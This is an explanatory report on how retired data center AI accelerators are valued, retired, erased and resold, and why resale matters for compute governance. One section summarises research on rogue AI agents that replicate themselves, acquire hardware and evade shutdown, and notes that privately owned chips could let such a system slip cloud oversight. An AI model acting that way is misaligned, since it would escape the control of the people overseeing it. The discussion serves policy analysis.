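# Resale of Retired Data Center AI Accelerators

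## Data center accelerators and why their second owners matter

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data center graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) do the same job. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and other businesses buy accelerators in bulk, run them for some years and then replace them, usually while most still work. Many of the old chips reach a second owner through firms that clear out data centers, brokers or online marketplaces.

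Most resale of retired accelerators is ordinary trade in used equipment, but it matters to AI policy because many plans for controlling dangerous AI depend on someone being able to cut off its computing power. That is much easier when the user rents the chips than when the user owns them. How much resale weakens these plans depends partly on what an old chip can do.

### What decides what a chip can run

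A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running the model, known as inference, means holding those numbers in the accelerator's memory and reading through them to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. Memory size is the first constraint, because a model that does not fit will not run, or will run very slowly from another part of the machine. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the memory needed for Meta's Llama 3 at 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter version and 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter version. The key-value cache, a running record of the text so far, needs additional memory. For the larger model, it takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. Two accelerators with 80 GB each can hold that model for short texts, but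 long texts require a third.

An owner short of memory can also shrink the model. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and some methods get down to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 35 GB and fits on one 40 GB card, with a little room for the cache. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at around 1 terabyte, enough to fill thirteen 80 GB accelerators. Models of this size are often mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their parts for any one token but must keep all of them in memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that the owner therefore has to buy several GPUs for their memory alone, even to serve a single person.

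Once the model fits in memory, its speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read its memory. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), reading the weights again for each token. Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory limits decode, while arithmetic often limits prefill. Dividing the bandwidth by the size of the model gives a rough ceiling on tokens per second for one user. Nvidia's A100, at 2,039 GB per second, can read the 16 GB Llama about 127 times a second, so it cannot write more than about 127 tokens a second. The older V100, at 900 GB per second, is limited to about 56. Serving many users at once raises total output because each pass through the weights then produces a token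 for every user.

Arithmetic speed matters for prefill and above all for training, the far longer process that produces the weights in the first place. Engineers relate it to bandwidth with the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth, and *I* is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it reads. When a chip decodes for one user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so *I* is about 1. An A100 needs about 153 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so during such decoding they are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Training is the opposite case because each weight is used for many tokens each time it is read. Patel and Singh estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one A100 about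 640 years at its full rated speed.

The fourth property, the speed of the links between chips, matters once an owner spreads a model over several of them, because they must then pass partial results to one another for every token. Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, moves 600 GB per second between A100s, which Nvidia (2020) puts at almost ten times the rate of PCIe, the standard connector in ordinary servers. Ma and Patterson note that decoding sends small messages often, so the delay on each message matters more than the bandwidth.

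The table compares four generations of Nvidia's chips. Its V100 figures come from Nvidia's V100 data sheet (2019), most of the A100 figures from Nvidia's A100 data sheet, and the H100 and B200 performance figures from Patel and Singh. One TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second. Sellers often quote twice the arithmetic speed for the A100 and later chips, assuming that half the weights are zero and the chip can skip them.

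| Chip | Launch | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic | Rated power | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 112 TFLOPS (PCIe), 125 (SXM) | 250 W (PCIe), 300 W (SXM) | PCIe card or SXM module |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 1,555 to 2,039 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 250 to 300 W (PCIe), 400 W (SXM) | PCIe card or SXM module |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | about 990 TFLOPS | 700 W | SXM module (figures here); also a PCIe card |
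| B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | about 2,250 TFLOPS | 1,000 W | SXM module |

The year given for the V100 is for the PCIe card, which the *NVIDIA Tesla V100 PCIe videocard review* dates to June 2017. From the V100 to the B200, arithmetic speed grew about eighteenfold but memory bandwidth grew about ninefold. An old chip has therefore fallen further behind at training, which depends more on arithmetic speed, than at answering one person's questions, which depends more on bandwidth.

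The last column matters more to a second owner than to a first. A PCIe card fits an ordinary server slot but still needs a suitable server. The V100 card, for example, has no fan of its own and relies on the server's airflow. An SXM module mounts on a special board, and Nvidia sells the A100 in this form in sets of four or eight, connected by NVLink through the board. PCIe versions of the A100 can also use NVLink, but only through a bridge that joins cards together. Someone who buys a loose SXM module can't use it without a matching board and server.

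### Who owns accelerators and who handles them afterwards

The largest first owners are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), the companies with the biggest data centers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Enterprises, from banks to drug companies, buy accelerators for their own work and keep them on their own premises or in leased space.

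An owner can hire an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm to remove old machines, erase their data, test them, and resell or recycle them. Brokers buy and sell equipment in batches or match buyers with sellers, sometimes without handling the goods. Refurbishers repair and test machines, or rebuild them from parts. One company may do all of these jobs, and a chip may pass through several companies before it is used again.

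### Renting and owning as points of control

Regulators are interested in computing hardware because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the argument. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is also easy to measure. Suppliers can refuse someone a chip, which isn't possible with an algorithm already in circulation, and very few companies can make the chips.

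Cloud providers have much of the practical control. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed making these providers intermediaries for regulation. They argued that providers already have most of the information needed to tell what type of work a customer is running and how much computing it has used, without looking at confidential data.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes what a provider that rents out accelerators can monitor and control. The provider can see from billing and operating records which accelerators a customer has, for how many hours, how they are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. Software using signals like these has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The provider can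 also ask who the customer is, who is behind the company and what the computing is for, and it can stop the work on its machines by ending the rental.

In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reporting on very large clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari sees this as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, though how accurate it would be against someone determined to evade it is still unknown. Customers can also get around controls on cloud providers. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the work among several others, some of them abroad, so that no single provider sees all of it.

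Before a sale, a hardware seller can ask a buyer the same questions as a cloud company, but afterwards the seller has no usage records and no way to switch the chip off. Electricity suppliers still have some hold on the new owner, as do data center operators if the owner leases space from them. But they cannot tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation by power consumption alone, and a single server draws too little power to stand out. Engineers have proposed building meters and locks into chips, but the accelerators now nearing retirement predate these features. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips would have it.

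### Who might use this way out

One possible user is an AI agent acting without human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described one version, called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) listed identity checks, realistic security measures and the need to maintain a lasting deployment among the few hurdles that still kept models from replicating on their own.

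*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) showed that models could copy themselves from one test machine to the next with no human help. Yet company rules on self-replication have loosened. According to the paper, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger one of its higher tiers of safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release. The paper also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which by the end of 2025 had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

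It is unclear whether such an agent would turn to second-hand hardware. It would need money, as it would for a rental, but also a person or company to take delivery of the machines, install them and keep them powered. The worry is more about what happens after it obtains them. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is fairly simple technically while they are confined to data centers, but much harder once they have spread to computers elsewhere. The paper recommends strict identity checks at cloud providers and similar services to keep a rogue system from gathering resources. If those checks become effective, any way around them will matter more, including owning hardware.

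People who want to avoid oversight seem the more likely users, if only because they can already take delivery of hardware and handle it. Barnett considers a future in which governments decide to restrict AI and find that they can no longer locate the hardware. He wants to preserve the option of moving every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers and sending new chips only there. Relatively few large data centers now hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. He expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow unless governments intervene, and thinks that wide dispersal might be effectively irreversible. His examples are smuggling, stockpiling by governments, and states that refuse to cooperate. Resale also disperses chips, but more slowly and mostly legally.

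Whether a few dispersed chips matter depends on whether the danger comes from training a model or from running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, by Barnett's figures, and a buyer would struggle to assemble that many from used lots unnoticed. Running the finished model takes only a few. Sastry and colleagues advised regulators to leave small-scale AI computing alone, to guard against harms such as the loss of privacy. That advice is sound as long as no widely available model is dangerous when run on a few chips. Barnett sees the possibility of such a model as a reason to prevent its training, because policing all the hardware that could run it may be prohibitively difficult.

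Most buyers are very likely ordinary firms and researchers who want cheap computing, unlike the rogue agent or the evader. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), from Cambridge, Oxford and the company Quettaflop AI, are probably closer to the usual buyer. They built a 128-GPU cluster entirely from second-hand parts, including V100s, and ran it for a year. Any rule aimed at the rare dangerous buyer would also affect these ordinary buyers.

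Whether the trade opens a real gap in control depends on whether the retired chips can run models worth worrying about, whether anyone tracks them after the sale well enough for a government to find them again, and how many of them will reach the open market.

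## When operators retire accelerators

The number of capable chips that reach the open market depends first on when their owners retire them. People who argue about that date often mean different things by a chip's lifetime. A chip's physical lifetime ends when it breaks. Its accounting lifetime, or useful life, is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost. Its economic lifetime ends when the owner would make more money by switching it off or replacing it with something newer. Operators mostly retire chips for economic reasons.

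### How often accelerators break

A widely repeated estimate that data center GPUs last one to three years goes back to 2024, when Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. The quotation came from an investor writing as Tech Fund, and Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's name. The architect reportedly said that a GPU survives one or two years, or three at most, at the usual load of 60 to 70 percent. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) repeated the figure in August 2026 and blamed constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance.

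Records from large machines suggest a much longer life. Some of the best records for fairly recent chips come from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Delta's logs for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults that the chips could not repair.

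*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) converts these counts into yearly replacement rates of 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100. The arithmetic is right, but the rates are based on only six failed cards. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100 and 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100. Delta's chips may also have been used less heavily than many in commercial data centers, since their average utilization was 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. Even at a steady replacement rate of 3 percent a year, though, five chips in six would last six years.

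*Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger fleet of older chips, the 27,756 V100s in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer, from January 2020 to May 2022. It counts double-bit errors, in which two bits flip in the same word of memory and the chip can detect the damage but not correct it. These errors occurred in 112 of the GPUs, or 0.4 percent, and the monthly count stayed about level. The laboratory decommissioned 11 of the 33 GPUs that had more than one such error. These figures cover one kind of memory error, not all replacements, so they aren't comparable with Delta's rates.

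Zeoli cites the same 0.4 percent as the result of five and a half years at over 80 percent utilization, which is too generous because the paper covers less than two and a half years. The average power draw of Summit's V100s also clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, compared with Nvidia's rating of 300, so they mostly ran far below the steady load of a busy AI data center. This matters because GPUs that had worked harder over their lives were more prone to memory errors. High temperatures made little difference.

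Some fleets do wear out early. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its figure for hardware wear on Titan, an older Oak Ridge machine whose 18,688 GPUs ran for an average of about 2.8 years before failing. A three-year physical life is therefore possible, but the records from Delta and Summit show no sign of it in the V100, A100 or H100. Those records also don't show how these chips fare in their seventh or eighth year. Evidence on chips that old comes mainly from operators' statements. According to Zeoli, Alphabet's infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization.

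Another alarming figure, a failure rate of 9 percent a year, comes from a misreading of Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model. By Zeoli's account of Meta's paper, the run used 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops and GPU memory another 72. Dividing those 220 stops by the number of GPUs and scaling up to a year gives the familiar number:

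(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

But Meta counted interrupted jobs, not permanently failed cards. The chips in such a run work in step, so a fault in one stops them all until the operators restart the job, and the faulty chip often returns to service. An A100 or H100 with a memory fault, for instance, can replace the damaged row of memory with one of 512 spares at its next reset. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 critical errors during the study, about 3,700 for every card that the operators replaced. Most came from the unit that manages memory access, where faulty software can also cause errors.

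### Useful life in company accounts

A company that buys a server deducts the cost from its profits over the server's useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts (straight-line depreciation). Zeoli puts the cost of an H100 bought in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Depreciation is then $6,667 a year over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. Assuming a longer useful life therefore raises reported profit in the early years without changing what the company paid.

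Amazon raised the useful life it assumed for its servers from three years to four in January 2020 because it found that they lasted longer, according to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*. Google and Microsoft followed, and by 2023 or 2024 all three used six years. As theCUBE Research points out, these changes came before the surge in AI spending, so the assumption applied to AI servers was made for a different mix of equipment.

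The companies' depreciation periods then diverged. Amazon cut its period from six years to five for part of its fleet from January 1, 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU prices*. Also in 2025, Meta lengthened its own to 5.5 years. In September 2026, Zeoli still gave six years as the usual figure on hyperscalers' books. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* reports that neoclouds use cycles of four to five years. Lenders are even more cautious. Zeoli says loans secured on GPUs run for three to five years and fall within the term of a customer's contract.

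In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known from *The Big Short*, accused the big technology companies of overstating these lives to inflate their reported profits. According to a Korean news report, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026), he argued that better chips arrive so quickly that a GPU has an economic life of only two or three years, so a company that spreads the cost over five or six records too little expense each year. Burry estimated the shortfall at $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

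The industry replied with examples, collected in Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully utilized. Mike Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rebooked them at 95 percent of the original price. 박 reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called it absurd to think that GPUs are worthless after three years.

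Kress and Intrator both have GPUs to sell or rent. Full utilization also doesn't quite rebut Burry, since a fully used chip can still earn far less than it used to. Earnings are a better test. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He expects it to earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years if it rents at $2.35 an hour. An asset with a two- or three-year life would earn little after its third year, so Burry's number looks wrong.

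Zeoli's suspicion of the accounts is better founded. Half of that H100's income arrives in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. The charge equals 21 percent of the chip's net cash in year one and 56 percent in year six, so a company whose fleet is mostly new looks more profitable than it will once the fleet has aged. Zeoli would prefer a schedule that charges $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the last, for the same total of $40,000.

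### When an old chip is worth running

The purchase price of a chip is gone whatever its owner does next, so it has no bearing on whether to keep it. That leaves the rent the chip can earn and the cash it takes to keep it running, mostly for electricity, cooling and space. If *r* is the hourly rent, *u* the share of hours for which customers rent the chip, and *c* the hourly running cost, the owner should

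keep the chip while *u* × *r* > *c*

*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a chip is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output, regardless of its depreciation schedule.

The A100 passes this test easily. In September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, by Zeoli's figures, and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. Electricity made up $0.05 of that, and nearly all the rest was colocation (rented space in someone else's data center). An A100 that is always rented brings in between two and a half and four times its running cost. It covers that cost if it is rented 39 percent of the time at the lower rate, or 25 percent at the higher one.

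The margin is thinner at the lowest rents. On November 14, the cheapest A100 PCIe card on Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their GPUs, cost $0.534 an hour, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. At that price, the owner must rent the card out three-quarters of the time to cover $0.40 an hour. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* shows offers as low as $0.14 an hour for the same card and $0.053 for a V100. An owner paying Zeoli's colocation rate would lose money at those prices, but they are the lowest listings among more than 35 providers and a poor guide to typical rents.

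An owner with free space might keep running an A100 after a neocloud in leased space would retire it. Colocation makes up about nine-tenths of the chip's running cost, so an owner with a spare room, enough power and a way to cool the machine can run it for a fraction of what the neocloud pays. The same rule applies to a laboratory that uses the chip itself, except that *r* is then the rent it avoids paying to a cloud company. A chip can therefore reach the end of its economic life for one owner while still being well worth having for the next. A good resale price also brings retirement forward, because an owner gains by selling as soon as a buyer offers more than the chip's remaining income is worth.

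### When a new chip deserves the power more

The first rule doesn't account for the newer chips that an old chip could displace. Many operators have a fixed supply of electricity and could use all of it for newer chips, so they need to compare what each chip earns per kilowatt.

Let *p* be the power each chip needs, in kilowatts, including its share of the server, and let *K* be the new chip's price spread over the hours of its expected life. Per kilowatt, the old chip earns (*r* − *c*) ÷ *p* each hour, while the new one earns (*r* − *c* − *K*) ÷ *p* with its own figures. Running costs rise roughly in line with power, so *c* ÷ *p* is about the same on both sides and cancels out. If customers rent both chips for the same share of the time, the operator should

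replace the old chip when *r*(old) ÷ *p*(old) < (*r*(new) − *K*) ÷ *p*(new)

A comparison between keeping an old chip and replacing it includes the price of the new chip, which the owner can still decide not to buy, but not the price of the old one, which the owner has already paid.

It is better to compare an A100 with a B200 by the power of the whole server than by that of the chip alone. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts and its eight-GPU B200 server at about 14.3, or 0.81 and 1.79 kilowatts per chip. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, quotes B200 rents in early December 2026 from two firms that track the market: $8.92 an hour from Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026) estimates that a cloud company recovers the chip's cost in about nine months at current rents. At Ornn's rent, nine months of constant use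 comes to roughly $59,000. Spread over three years, without interest, that is $2.23 an hour.

| Chip and rent | Rent per hour | Capital cost per hour | Power per chip | Earned per kilowatt each hour, after capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, low rent | $1.02 | already paid | 0.81 kW | $1.26 |
| A100, high rent | $1.58 | already paid | 0.81 kW | $1.94 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $2.23 | 1.79 kW | $2.46 |
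| B200, Ornn | $8.92 | $2.23 | 1.79 kW | $3.74 |

On these numbers, the B200 earns more per kilowatt than the A100 in every case, so an operator short of power should replace its A100s. The result is less certain than it looks, because the A100 rents date from September and the B200 rents from December. Ornn's B200 figure rose 40 percent in the three months to December. If A100 rents rose as much, an A100 at the highest rent now earns $2.72 per kilowatt each hour, more than a B200 does at SemiAnalysis's rent.

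A buyer also has to consider the B200's earnings over its whole life. If A100 rents stay where they were in September, the B200 must average $5.71 an hour for three years to beat an A100 that rents for $1.58, or $4.47 to beat one that rents for $1.02. B200 rents may not average that much, since H100 rents fell by more than half between summer 2023 and early 2025. An operator may also have to rebuild an older hall before it can power and cool the new servers, which adds to *K*.

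Where replacing an A100 with a B200 is more profitable, the A100 still earns more than it costs to run, so it is worth buying for anyone with spare power. A shortage of power in large data centers is therefore more likely than wear to put good chips on the used market.

### What operators have done

Cloud providers have kept old chips for a long time. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's Azure scheduled its K80, P100 and P40 rentals to end in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those chips came out. It scheduled its V100 rentals to end in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. According to Zeoli, Google Cloud shut down its last P100 rentals on September 21, 2026, three years after Azure had planned to, so the chip had no fixed retirement date. Trail of Bits' *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) noted that Amazon's cloud was keeping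 old GPUs that Google and Microsoft had dropped.

These ages run from a chip's launch to the date the cloud provider stopped renting it out. A card bought late in the production run would be younger at that point, and the provider may then keep its machines for its own work or sell them. Trail of Bits, a security company that wanted old GPUs for its research, asked what happens to ten-year-old server GPUs and found nobody who knew.

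Either rule could explain why Azure dropped the V100 when it did, since the date alone doesn't show what the chips were earning or what replaced them. Software may also have mattered, because Nvidia had dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming platform a month earlier. The dates do show that a service life of seven years or more is normal, at least for chips released before the AI boom.

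Rents have been much less steady since the boom. Zeoli reports that the H100's rent on the spot market, where customers rent without a long commitment, fell from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $4.77 in mid-2024 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 but rose to $2.35 by March 2026, when CoreWeave was also reporting higher prices for A100s, H100s and H200s. CITP had proposed rents as a test of whether demand for older chips is as strong as Nvidia says, and found little sign that it was. By that test, the 2026 increases support Nvidia's claim.

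The rise came while the price of AI output was falling. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, links the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged as prices came down, which increased the demand for computing. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that demand for such models keeps older GPUs earning. SiliconANGLE similarly describes a chip that trains models for two years, answers users in real time for two more, and then does batch work that isn't urgent. An operator may therefore keep a chip for years after retiring it from training.

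Higher rents affect the two rules differently. They delay the point at which an old chip stops covering its costs, but they also raise the reward for filling scarce power with new chips. For much of 2026 the first effect was probably stronger, if only because new chips were hard to get, and an operator that can't get a B200 has no reason to unplug an A100. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis's data, says that contracts of up to five years had locked up almost all new capacity.

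CoreWeave's recent deal is the clearest case of an owner keeping old chips in use. In August 2026 Intrator disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. He added that prices for earlier generations were "at or above where it was years ago." He cannot have meant 2020, when Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100, because rents have since fallen by about 18 percent a year on average, by Zeoli's estimate. The contract fits the first rule well but seems to go against the second, unless CoreWeave got a good price or could not easily put new chips in the same place. According to Tom's Hardware, power constraints and legacy infrastructure keep such chips profitable. When new data centers have to wait for electricity, even old chips gain value if they are already plugged in.

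SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly drop for most types of contract, as 华尔街见闻 reports. SemiAnalysis attributed the drop to new supply, including about 300 megawatts of capacity that new US export rules had taken from foreign customers. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, and that rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising. His company SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

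Some customers also had more computing than they needed. Brokers told The Information in December that AI startups were quietly trying to pass on surplus servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, also from The Information, described a sudden excess of supply. But staff at Ornn and Silicon Data, which compile rent indexes, told TechCrunch that they had seen at most a single small dip after the export rules and no evidence of weaker demand (article carried in Ukrainian by Сизов).

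So far this loosening gives owners little reason to scrap or sell old chips. A100 rents would have to fall another 61 to 75 percent from their September level to reach the running cost of $0.40. A modest fall in B200 rents would weaken the case for replacing A100s, unless the price of a new B200 fell too. Owners are also mostly renting surplus capacity to other tenants. When Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, SpaceX offered them for rent from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, which Parekh puts at 23 percent below the market rate.

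## How retired machines leave the data center

Retired accelerators sit in servers that also contain processors, network cards and drives holding data. Before selling the accelerators, the operator has to remove the data and decide what to do with each part. Contracts it signed when it bought the machine may limit its choices.

### From the last job to the loading dock

The operator first drains the rack by sending it no new work and either letting running jobs finish or moving them to other machines. Users may also have to move their stored data. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California had retired three supercomputers, including Sierra, by October 2025. It told users to copy their files elsewhere before the storage systems shut down on November 3 (LLNL, 2025).

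Staff then check the serial numbers of the servers and main parts against the operator's records, so they can catch a missing drive before the rack leaves the building. Next they erase or remove the drives and test the accelerators. They typically run heavy calculations for several hours to check whether the chip maintains its rated speed without overheating, and they also read the memory errors the card has logged.

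What appears to be a sample report from SiliconX, a company that assesses used GPUs, shows how much money can depend on this test. Two of the 24 GPUs in the report had too many uncorrectable memory errors and were assigned to a smelter, for an estimated $340 in recovered materials. The report put the median price of a used H100 module at $27,400 in April 2026. Even if these numbers are only illustrative, scrapping such chips untested would be careless.

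Finally, a crew disconnects the power and network cables and removes the rack. Newer machines often have liquid cooling, so the crew must also drain them. Jim O'Grady, who runs the used-equipment business of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), told ITPro's *The long goodnight* that liquid cooling makes the work much more complex and doubted that many other firms could handle it. HPE would benefit if few other firms could, but the difficulty is real. The next owner also needs suitable plumbing.

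The order of these steps varies. Some owners leave the testing to an ITAD firm, while the largest do most of the work themselves. Microsoft sends retired servers to its Circular Centers, which are dedicated areas on its data center campuses. According to Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program*, its software plans a route for each component and gives staff exact disposal instructions, including security requirements.

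### Erasing the data

An accelerator's main memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip must refresh it many times a second. Once the power goes off, the contents, including any model weights or customer data, normally fade within seconds or minutes. Drives are designed to keep data without power. A solid-state drive traps electrons behind an insulating layer, where they can stay for years, and a hard disk stores data in the magnetization of its surface.

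The SiliconX report therefore marks erasure as not applicable for all 24 GPUs, but as done for the three servers that held them. An accelerator card does have a little permanent memory for its firmware and settings. This memory doesn't normally contain customers' data, but a cautious owner may want to check or rewrite it.

The usual American reference for erasing data is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, or Special Publication 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* describes the three methods:

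- Clear overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which stops casual recovery.
- Purge uses stronger techniques that also defeat a well-equipped laboratory.
- Destroy makes the drive itself unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

Clearing or purging a drive generally leaves it fit for resale. One way to purge is cryptographic erase, which works on drives that encrypt everything they store. The owner destroys the encryption key, which makes the data left on the drive unreadable. This takes moments, while overwriting a large drive can take hours. However, the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the encryption properly and that no copy of the key survives.

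In September 2025, Revision 2 of SP 800-88 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 version, which helped staff choose a technique for a particular device. Under the new version, an organization should set up a sanitization program with methods and controls that match the sensitivity of its information, and should assess how far it can trust a vendor's implementation of the clear and purge methods. Revision 2 covers cryptographic erase but leaves other techniques to documents such as the engineering standard IEEE 2883 and National Security Agency specifications. An operator that promises to follow SP 800-88 therefore still has to say which technical standard it uses. It will also want proof of the work, usually an erasure certificate.

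Data security is a good reason to shred some drives, but not accelerators. An owner may still shred them if its rules require destroying whole servers, or if nobody wants to argue for an exception.

### Where the parts go

Hyperscalers usually move replaced accelerators to other in-house work first, according to Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, who spoke to ITPro. Parts can also become spares. Microsoft puts harvested components through the same tests as new ones before using them to repair servers still in use, and gives priority to parts it can no longer buy.

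When a company retires its last servers of a generation, it no longer needs the spares it kept for them. Internal reuse may therefore delay the sale of many chips and then bring them to market together.

Supercomputers commonly go back to their manufacturer. Mark Parsons, who directs the supercomputing center at the University of Edinburgh, told ITPro that the supplier of a big system normally has the right to dispose of it, often in exchange for a lower purchase price. The supplier can resell the machine, recycle it, or use its parts to maintain similar systems. At two sites, HPE handles about 4.3 million items a year, roughly half of them from data centers, and says it finds a new use for 83 percent.

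An owner that keeps the disposal rights can sell retired hardware outright to an ITAD firm. Microsoft, for example, auctions harvested components on an online platform, the Circularity Hub, where only ITAD firms it has approved may bid. The highest bidder then decides who gets the parts next.

In a consignment deal, the ITAD firm sells the equipment on the owner's behalf and keeps a share of the price. The owner may earn more this way but has to wait, and prices may fall in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm takes 20 percent and the price drops 10 percent before a buyer appears. For each $100 of today's value, the owner receives

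$100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = $72

An outright offer above $72 would have been better. Consignment suits owners who expect prices to hold up or who think the firm's cash offer is too low.

Brokers can also try to sell a whole cluster to one buyer, which keeps the servers, network equipment and accelerators together. Keeping them together matters most for SXM modules, which need their matching boards. The alternative is to harvest the parts and sell them separately. Microsoft harvests components that are plentiful, in demand and easy to remove, and suggests selling the whole machine when a valuable part is hard to remove.

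Destruction is the last resort for most equipment, but some working parts are destroyed because of contracts. Microsoft says some agreements with manufacturers forbid it to resell certain components, in some cases until their warranty support expires. It can store such parts until then or recycle them. It doesn't say whether these components include accelerators.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each exit, though individual contracts differ.

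| Exit | Who bears the risk of a low price | Who chooses the next user |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reuse | The operator | The operator |
| Return to the manufacturer | The manufacturer, if it agreed the terms in advance | The manufacturer |
| Outright sale to an ITAD firm | The ITAD firm | The ITAD firm |
| Consignment | The operator | The ITAD firm, within any limits in the contract |
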